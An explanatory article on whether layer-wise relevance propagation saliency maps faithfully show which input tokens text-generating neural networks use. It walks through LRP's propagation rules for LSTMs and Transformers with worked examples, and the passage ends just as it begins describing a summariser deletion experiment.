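# Whether saliency maps from layer-wise relevance propagation show which input a neural network uses

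## What it means for a saliency map to show what a network uses

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining individual outputs of a neural network. Researchers introduced it for image classifiers in 2015 and have since adapted it to networks that process text, including ones that translate and summarise. LRP starts from the network's score for an output and distributes that score back through the layers until every part of the input has a share. Colouring the input according to these shares produces a saliency map, which highlights the parts that seem to have mattered. Whether the network relied on those parts is a separate question that has proved hard to answer.

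### A model that reads one text and writes another

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. A simple function usually transforms the sum before it passes to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a long list of numbers.

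Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, sort language models by whether they have an encoder, a decoder or both. Encoder-only models such as BERT represent a text, while decoder-only models such as GPT-4 continue a text token by token. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 and BART do both, which suits them to sequence-to-sequence tasks such as translation and summarisation, which turn one text into another.

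Suppose such a model is translating "Le chat dort". The encoder reads the French and produces a list of numbers for each word. The decoder then writes the English one token at a time. Once it has written "The cat", it uses those two words as input when choosing the next token. The output so far is called the target prefix. The decoder also receives information about the French through attention. The model computes a weight for each French word, with the weights adding up to 1, and gives the decoder the weighted average of the encoder's lists. From the prefix and this average, the decoder computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which is a raw score that the model later turns into a probability. If "sleeps" has the highest logit, the model writes "sleeps", adds it to the prefix and repeats the process for the next token.

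The decoder runs a separate computation for each token it writes, with both the source text and the target prefix as inputs. An explanation that covers only the source leaves out an input the decoder receives at every step.

A saliency map, also called an attribution, gives each input token a score for how much it mattered to one output, such as the logit of "sleeps". In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) note that papers often don't name the intended user of such a map, and that the implied user is typically a developer who wants to understand a model and perhaps improve it. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists errors, failure modes and biased behaviour among the things an explanation can expose. For example, if a summariser gets a name wrong and the map highlights a similar name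 three paragraphs down, the developer might suspect that the model confused the two names. If the map instead highlights the target prefix and hardly anything in the article, the model may have relied mostly on the summary it had written so far.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced LRP, contains an early example of this kind of finding. It applied the method to neural networks and to an older kind of image classifier. In its explanations of the older classifier's decisions about aeroplane photographs, blue sky seemed to count towards "aeroplane", and the plane's tail consistently counted against it. A cat detector of the same type responded to wood and plaster with a fur-like texture. Accuracy figures alone would not have revealed either pattern.

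### Why attention weights lost their standing as an explanation

For text, many papers used an older method that took less computation: they presented attention weights as showing which words the model had used. Attention already yields one number per source token, and in translation the large weights often link words that are translations of each other.

Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They trained recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Neither expectation held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the attention weights and the effect of leaving out each word was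 about 0.3, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In one task with newsgroup posts, it was 0.05 for one of the two classes.

Jain and Wallace's best-known example is a bad review that the model scored at 0.01, firmly negative, with a heavy attention weight on the word "waste". They constructed another set of weights for the same review that favoured "was" instead, and the score was still 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the score by a median of 0.006. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) tested the effect of erasing the intermediate representations that attention averages, and found that the weights were only noisy predictors of even those representations' importance.

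Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a model learns the parts that compute its attention weights together with all its other parts, so substituting other weights one review at a time reveals little about the model. In their view, attention offers an explanation, though not necessarily the only one. They also tested whether these tasks needed attention at all. On one set of news articles, making all the weights equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so a task like that cannot settle whether attention explains anything.

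Wiegreffe and Pinter's other experiment seems more telling. They trained whole models to reach the same predictions with different weights, and succeeded, though the weights differed less than before. They then used the weights in a simple classifier that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this classifier scored 0.905 with the ordinary weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, so the learned weights do carry information about which words matter.

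Bastings and Filippova give the main reason why attention can carry some information but still fail to measure importance. A weight describes a single point in the computation, and by then the encoder may already have mixed information from the whole sentence into each word's list of numbers. A heavy weight on "chat" is therefore a weight on whatever the encoder has stored at that position. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, also found that attention sometimes highlights commas, full stops and separator marks. They trace this to the weights themselves, which can carry extra information that later layers use.

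Most of this debate concerned classifiers, which may not need attention. The results need not transfer to models that generate text, since Bastings and Filippova cite work in which a translation model got substantially worse when its attention weights were made equal. More recently, Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, shifted attention towards articles, prepositions and punctuation in four text-generating models, and confirmed that those tokens received 16–24% more of it. Two models behaved as before, one showed early signs of harm, and the last had mixed effects that cancelled out. The models were small, with at most 3.2 billion parameters, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at short distances, whereas the behaviour they tested involved longer ones. Still, the results are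 hard to reconcile with the idea that more attention means more influence.

### Relevance in a single neuron

LRP takes the whole path from output to input into account. Bach and colleagues define it by a constraint: the relevance in each layer must add up to the same total, from the output score down to the pixels or tokens. This is conservation. Many recipes could satisfy it, and the basic one is the ε rule, under which each input to a neuron receives relevance in proportion to what it added to that neuron's sum:

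relevance of an input = (input × weight ÷ sum) × relevance of the neuron

If a neuron has inputs 1 and 2 and weights 3 and −1, the first input adds 1 × 3 = 3 to the sum and the second adds 2 × (−1) = −2, so the output is 1. If this output is the score being explained, the neuron's relevance is also 1. The first input then receives a relevance of (3 ÷ 1) × 1 = 3 and the second receives (−2 ÷ 1) × 1 = −2. These sum to 1, so the total relevance is conserved. Negative relevance means that an input lowered the output.

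We can measure each input's effect by setting it to zero and subtracting the new output from the original output of 1. Without the first input the neuron outputs −2, so the difference is 1 − (−2) = 3. Without the second it outputs 3, so the difference is 1 − 3 = −2. These differences equal the relevances. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) states that in any purely linear network, one that only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, an input's relevance equals its leave-one-out score, the change in output when that input alone is removed.

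The ε in the rule's name is a small number in the denominator that limits the relevances when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. If the second input had contributed −2.99 instead of −2, the sum would be 0.01, and without ε the two inputs would receive 300 and −299 times the neuron's relevance. Adding ε shrinks these values, but relevance is then no longer fully conserved. In the original example, an ε of 0.1 gives relevances of about 2.73 and −1.82, which add up to 0.91, so about 0.09 is lost. Relevance can also be lost to a neuron's bias, a constant that many neurons add to their sum.

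Conserving relevance also does not make a decomposition unique or guarantee that it is meaningful, as Bach and colleagues state. Their counterexample applies to this neuron too. Dividing its output of 1 in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution gives the inputs relevances of 0.6 and 0.4. These add up to 1, but the second input gets positive relevance even though it lowered the output.

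LRP's scores can stop matching the effect of removing an input when the neuron passes its sum through a common function that turns every negative number into zero. The output is still 1, and LRP still gives 3 and −2, because the ε rule depends only on the sum. But removing the first input now lowers the output from 1 to 0, a difference of 1 where the relevance is 3. Real networks contain many such functions. *What is relevant in a text document?* extended LRP from pixels to words, giving each input variable a score for or against a decision. Models that write text, however, also multiply computed quantities by one another, as attention does, and need further rules for that.

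### What "uses" means

The neuron suggests that a network uses an input token for a given output if the output would have been different without that token. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this counterfactual definition to David Hume and to the philosopher David Lewis, who made it precise in 1973. The definition fits what a developer wants to know and does not depend on the network's internal wiring. The leave-one-out score measures this kind of use directly, but it takes 1,001 runs of the model for an article of 1,000 tokens, while LRP takes one forward run and one backward run.

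The definition can still miss input that a network uses. Suppose an article mentions Lisbon twice, its summary mentions it once, and either mention in the article is enough for the model to produce the name. Each mention then gets a leave-one-out score near zero, although the model took the name from somewhere in the article. Mueller calls this overdetermination. Mueller also warns that dependence is not always transitive. If a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives, the survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, yet the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller is writing about experiments on a network's internal parts, but LRP also moves through a network one layer at a time, so its map may be misleading even if each step is reasonable.

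"Without that token" is also vague. One can delete the token, blank out the list of numbers that represents it or swap in another word, and the results may differ. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) defines each of 26 explanation methods by three choices: how it removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it looks at and how it summarises the feature's influence.

Some methods don't involve removing inputs. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Bastings and Filippova call this sensitivity and distinguish it from saliency. For the neuron above, the sensitivities are the weights, 3 and −1, while the contributions are 3 and −2, and both pairs are correct because they measure different things.

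In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn against reading attributions as causal effects, since most methods calculate a quantity relative to a chosen reference, and that quantity is causal only under assumptions that people rarely state. The counterfactual sense of "uses" is a reasonable choice for judging LRP, and most tests in the literature rely on it. However, a map that fails by that standard might still describe the computation correctly in some other sense.

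### Faithful and plausible

A saliency map is faithful, or "truthful" in some papers, if it reflects what the network's computation relied on. It is plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP is natural language processing), insist on distinguishing the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The worst outcome may be an explanation that convinces the judge but misrepresents the model.

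Asking people whether a map looks right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful, since people who already understood the model would not need the map. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out measuring whether users do better with explanations as a test of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

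A saliency map can't be checked directly because no list exists of the tokens a network relied on. Every number inside the network can be inspected, but as Sun puts it, the decision process is not directly observable. Researchers use indirect tests instead, each with its own assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) lists six families of tests. One of them relies on human perception and would, by Jacovi and Goldberg's reasoning, measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Tests that erase words usually assume that each word contributes independently of the others, which is seldom true of language. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, since any explanation simplifies. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than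 collect counterexamples.

Researchers use several indirect methods to check whether LRP shows what a text-generating model uses. In a deletion experiment on a summariser, they remove the words that the map marks as important and record how the summary changes. They can also prove mathematically what the propagation rules guarantee for every input, and construct networks on which the rules fail. Removal tests compare relevance with the effect of missing tokens across many inputs and against rival methods, but the model may fail on an incomplete sentence simply because it has never seen one like it. Researchers can also build inputs in which only certain tokens can lead to the right output, then check whether the relevance falls on those tokens. Averages over translation data show how the balance of relevance between source and target prefix shifts as a translation proceeds, even where individual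 maps are noisy. For long generated text, researchers must first decide which of several hundred output tokens a map should explain.

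## How LRP passes relevance back through models that write text

The ε rule assumes fixed weights, but attention weights depend on the input, as do the values they multiply. If an attention weight of 0.75 multiplies a 4 from the encoder, the result is 3, and the ε rule doesn't specify how to divide the relevance of that 3 between the weight and the 4. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide it since 2017, and the choice can lead to quite different maps for the same model.

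An LRP explanation starts from a score, usually the logit of the word the model has just written. If a translation model has just written "sleeps", that output receives relevance equal to its logit, and every other word in the vocabulary receives none. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, start instead from the difference between two logits, such as "sleeps" minus "sleep", to explain why a model preferred one verb form to the other. The rules for passing relevance back are the same in both cases.

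### Through a recurrent summariser

*Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization* (Tuckey, Broda and Russo, 2019) applies LRP to a model that summarises news articles. The model's encoder and decoder are both long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a type of recurrent network that updates a memory at every word. In this model the memory is a list of 254 numbers. The encoder reads the article both forwards and backwards, so its representation of a word can reflect the words before and after it. At each step the decoder combines its memory, the last word it wrote and an attention-weighted average of the encoder's representations.

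On its way back from the logit, relevance first meets ordinary weighted sums. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, wrote the ε rule for these sums in a form that also deals with the bias:

Rᵢ = (zᵢ + (ε + δ × b) ÷ N) ÷ (z + ε) × R

Here zᵢ is input i's contribution to the sum z, b is the bias, N is the number of inputs and R is the neuron's relevance. The small number ε takes the same sign as z, and the rule spreads its effect over the inputs so that it no longer absorbs any relevance. The bias keeps its share of the relevance when δ = 0, and the inputs split that share equally when δ = 1.

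Suppose a neuron has contributions of 3 and −2, a bias of 1, and a relevance of 2, equal to its sum. If we ignore the tiny ε, δ = 0 gives the inputs 3 and −2, which add up to 1, and the other 1 goes to the bias. δ = 1 splits the bias equally between the inputs, so they get 3.5 and −1.5, which add up to 2. Arras and colleagues used δ = 0 by default, while Tuckey and colleagues shared the bias out. Sharing the bias preserves the total, but it also gives relevance to inputs that were zero.

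Many neurons then pass their sum through a function that squashes or clips it. Such a function has one input and one output, so LRP passes the output's relevance to the input unchanged, which is called the identity rule.

The LSTM's memory is harder to deal with. At each word the network computes gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control the memory. One gate sets how much of the old memory to keep, another how much new information to add, and another how much of the memory to pass on. In each case the gate multiplies a number that carries the information. In their 2017 paper, Arras and colleagues proposed giving all the relevance of such a product to the information, or signal, and none to the gate:

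R(signal) = R(product), R(gate) = 0

Arras and colleagues argue that the gate still affects relevance under the signal-take-all rule, even though it receives none itself, because it helps determine the size of the product and therefore how much relevance the product receives. Suppose the old memory holds a 5 and its gate is 0.2, while new information, 3, has a gate of 1. The updated memory is 0.2 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 4. If its relevance is also 4, the ε rule gives the two products 1 and 3, and the signal-take-all rule passes these amounts on to the 5 and the 3. If both gates were fully open, the old memory would receive five eighths of the relevance instead of a quarter.

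The words that made a gate open or close still receive no relevance through that gate. Even so, the maps that Arras and colleagues drew for an LSTM that rates film reviews did assign relevance to negation, although "not" could work by changing how the network handles other words. When they explained the score for "very negative", the "n't" in "don't waste your money" received negative relevance, and negators before words of praise such as "worth" and "good" received positive relevance. These results are plausible, but that doesn't settle whether the maps are faithful.

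Tuckey and colleagues treat the attention weights as gates too. They pass the relevance of the attention average to the encoder's representations, each in proportion to its numbers multiplied by its attention weight, and give the weights none. The rest of the relevance stays in the decoder, where it is split between the last word written and the memory from the previous step. Every earlier step also used attention, so they repeat the procedure at each one, passing additional relevance to the encoder each time.

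In the encoder, LRP splits the relevance at each position between the two reading directions. The left-to-right part moves back towards the start of the article, and the right-to-left part moves towards its end. At each word, some relevance passes from the memory to that word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the input. Tuckey and colleagues' embeddings have 128 numbers, and a word's relevance is the sum of the relevance of all 128. Since relevance can be negative, a word with a total near zero may have large positive and negative parts that cancel.

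Each map explains the logit of one output word. The summariser writes up to 200 words per article, so explaining a whole summary can take 200 maps. Tuckey and colleagues computed maps for only the first 50 words, because the summaries often repeat themselves after that. Their maps colour only the article and leave out any relevance assigned to the summary words already written.

### Through a translator built from attention

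Most later models are Transformers, which have no running memory and use attention in every layer. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted LRP to a Transformer that translates English into French.

Each decoder layer in such a model has three parts. Self-attention collects information from the target prefix, cross-attention collects it from the encoder's final output, and a feed-forward block processes the result. A residual connection adds each part's input to its output, so information can also bypass the part. Encoder layers are similar but have no cross-attention.

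At each decoder layer, LRP passes some of the relevance that reaches cross-attention down the decoder and the rest to the encoder. Voita and colleagues describe this as relevance leaking to the encoder. After the lowest decoder layer, all the leaked relevance is at the top of the encoder, and the rules then carry it down through the encoder's layers to the source tokens.

Suppose a decoder has three layers and the total relevance is 1. If 0.3 leaks at the top layer, 0.2 at the middle one and 0.1 at the bottom one, the source tokens share 0.6 and the prefix tokens share the remaining 0.4. The decoder on its own doesn't conserve relevance, since the total inside it falls from 1 to 0.4, but source and prefix together do:

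R(source) + R(prefix) = 1

For the first token of a translation there is no prefix yet, so the source receives all the relevance. Tokens the model has not yet written always have zero relevance. The total relevance would normally equal the logit, but Voita and colleagues set it to 1 so that they can compare shares between steps.

Shares are easiest to interpret if none of them is negative. The ε rule can't guarantee this, so Voita and colleagues use the αβ rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately:

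Rᵢ = (α × zᵢ⁺ ÷ z⁺ + β × zᵢ⁻ ÷ z⁻) × R, with α + β = 1

Here zᵢ⁺ is the contribution of input i if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z⁺ is the sum of all positive contributions, including the bias if that is positive. zᵢ⁻ and z⁻ are defined the same way for negative contributions. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and its two inputs contribute 3 and −2. The first input then gets all of the relevance, whereas the ε rule would give the inputs 3 and −2. With α and β both at one half, each input gets 0.5, so the input that lowered the output appears to have raised it.

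Voita and colleagues chose α = 1 and β = 0 after looking at maps made with both set to one half, which they thought did not show reasonable patterns. The choice may well be right, but it was based on how plausible the maps looked. With these values, the maps also can't show that a token counted against the output. A source word that made the chosen translation less likely could get a relevance close to zero, just like a word the model ignored.

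### Three ways through an attention head

The rules differ most inside Transformer attention, which the formulas so far don't cover. An attention head, the unit that computes one set of attention weights, multiplies token representations by learned weights to get three kinds of lists of numbers, called queries, keys and values. In cross-attention, the query comes from the decoder position where the model is choosing the next token, and the keys and values come from the source tokens.

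The head multiplies the query by each source token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. Dividing by a constant gives a score xᵢ for each source token. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

sᵢ = exp(xᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The head outputs the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. It therefore multiplies computed numbers together in two steps, query by key and then weight by value, with the softmax in between.

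Suppose a translation model has written "The cat" and the head gives two French tokens, "dort" and "chat", scores of 1.1 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. Real values are long lists of numbers, but here each is a single number, 4 for "dort" and −4 for "chat". The output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 3 − 1 = 2, and suppose its relevance is also 2.

Voita and colleagues send relevance through every part of the head. For the softmax they use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function by its value at a reference point plus its slope times the distance from that point. Their reference point is zero, although they measure the slopes at the actual input. The contribution of score i to an attention weight f is then:

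f(0) ÷ n + (slope of f with respect to xᵢ) × xᵢ

where n is the number of scores. If all scores were zero, the softmax would give each of the two tokens a weight of 0.5, so each score starts with a contribution of 0.25. For the weight on "dort", the slope with respect to its own score is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so that score contributes 0.25 + 0.1875 × 1.1, or about 0.46. The score of "chat" contributes 0.25 + 0, which is 0.25. The αβ rule then sends about 65% of this weight's relevance to the score of "dort" and 35% to the score of "chat", even though the latter is zero.

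Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, criticise both steps. Giving relevance to a score of zero can make the numbers explode, because the next rule may have to divide by that score. They also object that Voita and colleagues' method distributes the full relevance of each product of a weight and a value twice, once to the weights and once to the values, which doubles the total. According to Arras and colleagues' 2025 paper, the method then restores the total by rescaling.

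CP-LRP avoids the difficulty by sending nothing through the softmax. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, start from an older method called gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. They show that it can create or destroy relevance in an attention head when the scores and the token representations vary together. This is likely, since the head computes the scores from those representations. Their remedy is to treat the attention weights as constants during the explanation. The head then becomes an ordinary weighted sum, and each value receives relevance in proportion to its contribution:

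R(vᵢ) = (sᵢ × vᵢ ÷ Σⱼ sⱼ × vⱼ) × R

In the example, the value of "dort" receives a relevance of 3, the value of "chat" receives −1, and the query and keys receive none. Arras and colleagues note that this is the signal-take-all rule again, with the attention weight as the gate.

In an encoder-decoder model, this choice affects how relevance is divided between source and prefix. The values in cross-attention all come from the encoder, so CP-LRP passes all the relevance of the head's output to the source. The prefix receives no relevance through the query, although the words "The cat" use the query to direct the head's attention to "dort". The prefix can still receive relevance through self-attention and the residual connections. A small prefix share in a CP-LRP map may therefore be partly a result of the rule.

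Achtibat and colleagues object that ignoring queries and keys makes the explanation less faithful, and AttnLRP, their alternative, sends relevance to both. It splits the relevance of every product equally between its two factors. They justify this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It averages what each player adds over all the orders in which the players could join. If an absent factor counts as zero, the product stays at zero until both factors are present, so whichever joins last adds the full amount. Each factor joins last in half of the orders and gets half the credit. Combined with the ε rule for the sum, this gives each weight and each value:

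½ × (sᵢ × vᵢ ÷ Σⱼ sⱼ × vⱼ) × R

When a weight multiplies a whole list of numbers, its relevance is the sum of these amounts over the list.

In the example, the values of "dort" and "chat" now get 1.5 and −0.5, and so do their weights. The weights' relevance must then go back through the softmax. For this, AttnLRP uses a Taylor expansion at the actual input:

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ × (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ × Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

The weights' relevances add up to 1, so the score of "dort" gets 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1) = 0.825. The score of "chat" gets nothing because it is zero. A bias absorbs the remaining 0.175. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the bias should absorb this part because the softmax gives every token an equal weight even when all the scores are zero, and no input accounts for that. The half-and-half rule divides the 0.825 equally, giving about 0.41 to the query and 0.41 to the key of "dort". So the source tokens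 get about 1.41 of the original 2, the decoder side gets 0.41 and the bias keeps the rest, whereas under CP-LRP the source tokens got all 2.

How much relevance the bias absorbs depends on the values. If "chat" had the same value as "dort", 4, the output would be 4 whatever the weights were. With a relevance of 4, the weights would receive 1.5 and 0.5, and the softmax rule would give the score of "dort" 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2) = 0. That seems sensible, because the scores wouldn't affect the output. But the bias would then absorb the entire half of the relevance that went to the weights, so the total on the map would fall below the logit.

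| Method | Proposed by | Values receive | Queries and keys receive | The softmax bias absorbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor expansion with the αβ rule | Voita and colleagues | A share, based on positive contributions only | A share, through the softmax | Nothing, because the scores divide the constant part equally |
| CP-LRP | Ali and colleagues | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| AttnLRP | Achtibat and colleagues | Half | Whatever the softmax rule passes on, in equal parts | What remains of the other half |

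Both CP-LRP and AttnLRP are in use. *Playing the network backward* still described the field in 2026 as divided between methods that pass relevance only through the values, including a new one called DAVE, and AttnLRP, which also passes it through the softmax. Tests that compare relevance with the effect of removing tokens have not settled which approach is better, because You and colleagues favour CP-LRP on their test and Achtibat and colleagues report better results for AttnLRP on theirs.

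### The other parts of a Transformer

Transformers also normalise their numbers in every layer. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are, with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. If every number in the list grows by 10%, so do the mean and the standard deviation, and the result hardly changes. Gradient × input therefore passes back almost no relevance in total. By Ali and colleagues' formula, only about a millionth gets through when the variance is 1 and the constant is 0.000001.

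CP-LRP solves this by treating the standard deviation as a constant too. The layer then only subtracts a mean and multiplies by a fixed number, which the ε rule can handle. Achtibat and colleagues reach the same result through a Taylor expansion at zero, so CP-LRP and AttnLRP agree on this layer. Voita and colleagues apply the formula they use for the softmax, including the equal division of the constant part.

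The feed-forward blocks of many recent models also contain gates. For these gates, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists the half-and-half rule rather than the signal-take-all rule used in LSTMs. The same list treats attention weights as constants, so a single explanation can use both ways of handling products.

For ordinary weighted sums there is also the γ rule, which gives positive contributions extra influence:

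Rᵢ = (zᵢ + γ × zᵢ⁺) ÷ Σⱼ (zⱼ + γ × zⱼ⁺) × R

This form applies when the neuron's sum is positive. If γ is 1, a neuron with contributions of 3 and −2 and a relevance of 1 passes 1.5 and −0.5 to its inputs. If γ is 0, it passes 3 and −2, as under the ε rule, and as γ grows the values approach the 1 and 0 of the αβ rule. Achtibat and colleagues use the γ rule for image models, where the ε rule produces noisy maps. They kept the ε rule for language models, where they saw no such noise.

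Attention by itself has no information about a token's position, so Transformers add it, either to the embeddings at the input or inside each attention layer. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that the usual rules don't count the relevance of this position information, and proves that leaving it out breaks conservation in models that add it at the input. Its proposed rules collect the position relevance, from every attention layer if necessary, and add it to the map. Ali and colleagues avoid part of the problem by treating the embedding and its position information together as the input, so the map shows relevance that belongs to a token's position as relevance of the token itself.

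### Computing relevance with modified gradients

Applying a separate formula at every layer is laborious, so many recent implementations use gradients instead, which neural network training software already computes in one backward pass. Arras and colleagues' 2025 paper proves, rule by rule, that gradient × input gives the same result as LRP after a few changes to the network's operations.

Layers of weighted sums need no change. Let g be the gradient of the explained score with respect to a neuron's sum z, and suppose the neuron's relevance is R = g × z. An input x that reaches this neuron through the weight w has a gradient of w × g. Multiplying this by x gives x × w × g, and since g = R ÷ z, the result is:

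(x × w ÷ z) × R

This is the ε rule with ε set to zero. The computer never carries out the division, so it doesn't need ε to guard against sums close to zero. An input that feeds several neurons gets the sum of the relevance they pass back to it.

Products do need a change. Take the weight of 0.75 and the value of 4, whose product is 3, and assume the product's gradient is 1, so that its relevance is 3. The gradient for the weight is 4 and the gradient for the value is 0.75, and gradient × input gives 3 to each. That makes 6 in total, twice what there was to distribute. To get the signal-take-all rule, the programmer marks the weight as a constant:

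product = constant(weight) × value

The product is still 3, and the model's output stays the same. But the software no longer computes a gradient for the weight, so the value gets all 3 and the weight gets nothing. For the half-and-half rule, the programmer splits the product into a normal half and a constant half:

product = ½ × weight × value + constant(½ × weight × value)

This is again 3, but both gradients are half as large, so the weight and the value get 1.5 each.

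The remaining rules work in the same way. In layer normalisation, the programmer marks the standard deviation as a constant. Writing a squashing function f(x) as x × constant(f(x) ÷ x) gives the identity rule, and writing a neuron's sum z as z⁺ × constant(z ÷ z⁺) gives the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0. AttnLRP's softmax rule needs no change, because it already equals gradient × input.

Ali and colleagues published this gradient trick for attention weights and normalisation in 2022. Arras and colleagues extended it to AttnLRP and compared its speed with that of LXT, the toolbox from Achtibat and colleagues that calculates relevance explicitly at each layer. The gradient version was 1.8 to 2 times as fast as LXT on a small BERT model and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a Llama model with a billion parameters. Explaining a summary or translation takes a separate backward pass for each output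 token, so the gradient version saves time on every token.

The same run gives the relevance of every neuron inside the network. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use the modified gradients to estimate how the output would change if they replaced a component's activity with its activity on another input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the approach to a Transformer that forecasts time series, and averages the absolute relevance over many inputs to estimate which variables matter for the forecast.

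With modified gradients, someone still has to find the right operations in each new model and rewrite them. In *Always Keep Your Promises* (December 2025), Lee and Millan Arias call this the main obstacle to using LRP more widely. They report that LXT needed its own adapted copy of each model it supported, namely the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, BERT and GPT-2 families and vision Transformers. None of these is an encoder-decoder model, although Achtibat and colleagues had tested AttnLRP on one, Flan-T5.

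Lee and Millan Arias's tool, DynamicLRP, applies a relevance rule to each operation in a model, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication. It works backwards through the computation graph, which the training software records while the model runs and also uses to compute gradients. A new architecture needs no new code if all its operations already have rules.

The graph stores only what gradients require. The gradient of a sum a + b is 1 for both terms, so the software doesn't keep a and b, but a relevance rule needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP handles this with what Lee and Millan Arias call a promise. It postpones the calculation at that addition and continues backwards until it finds stored numbers from which it can reconstruct a and b. It then completes the postponed step and updates the relevance along the path it has already covered, without going through the graph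 again.

DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, and these covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in the graphs of 15 architectures. It also ran on Flan-T5 without any code specific to that model, so the path from decoder to encoder no longer needs separate programming. Researchers still have to choose the rules. For an addition, such as the one in a residual connection, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance according to the absolute size of each term. Bach and colleagues had used this same division as their counterexample.

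## A deletion experiment on a summarisation model

LRP produces a map for every output word, whether or not the map is faithful. In 2019, Tuckey and colleagues tested the maps from their LSTM summariser by deleting words from the article according to their relevance and reading the new summaries. They concluded that the maps sometimes capture how the network uses its input and sometimes don't. This was an early attempt to check LRP on a model that generates text, and the evidence is thin. They also found that the maps for different words of a summary were almost the same, which the deletion test doesn't explain.

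### A weak summariser

Tuckey and colleagues rebuilt the basic model that See, Liu and Manning (2017) describe in *Get To The Point*. Both teams used CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles with short summaries. The articles average 781 tokens and the summaries 56. Tuckey and colleagues trained a network of 21 million weights on about 287,000 articles and their summaries, keeping only the first 400 words of each article. News articles usually begin with the most important information, so shortening them this way loses less than one might expect. See and colleagues got better summaries from the first 400 tokens than from the first 800.

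Attention is not the article's only route to the decoder, because the encoder's final memory also becomes the decoder's starting memory.

The summaries were poor. See and colleagues scored theirs with ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a summary shares with the reference summary. Their basic model scored 31.33, while copying the first three sentences of the article scored 40.34. The model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and writes an unknown-word token for any other word. For an article about Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidential election, it wrote two of these tokens instead of his name. It also wrote that his administration would "destabilize" the economy, where the article said it would thwart criminals. Other summaries ended in what See and colleagues call "repetitive nonsense". Tuckey and colleagues saw the same faults in their version, although its summaries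 usually reflected the general subject of the article.

A saliency map can be faithful even if the model is weak, because LRP explains the output the model produced, whether or not that output was good. But a weak model makes a deletion test harder to interpret, because it is difficult to see damage in a summary that was already bad.

### Fifty nearly identical maps

Tuckey and colleagues made a saliency map for each of the first 50 words of each article's summary. For any one article, all the maps highlighted mostly the same input words, with slight differences in strength, even when the output words were unrelated and far apart in the summary. One would expect the maps to differ more, since the words that lead a model to write "police" are presumably not the ones that lead it to write "beach" a sentence later.

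The attention weights changed sharply from one output word to the next, and the maps seemed unrelated to them. Tuckey and colleagues then left out the relevance that passes through attention to the encoder, and the maps hardly changed.

The maps also failed to highlight the word "video" in an article whose summary was largely about a video. Tuckey and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt the maps. It is a weak reason, because it depends on what a reader finds plausible. The model might have got "video" from a related word such as "footage", or it might write "video" often because many of its training articles mention one.

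### Deleting 7% of the article

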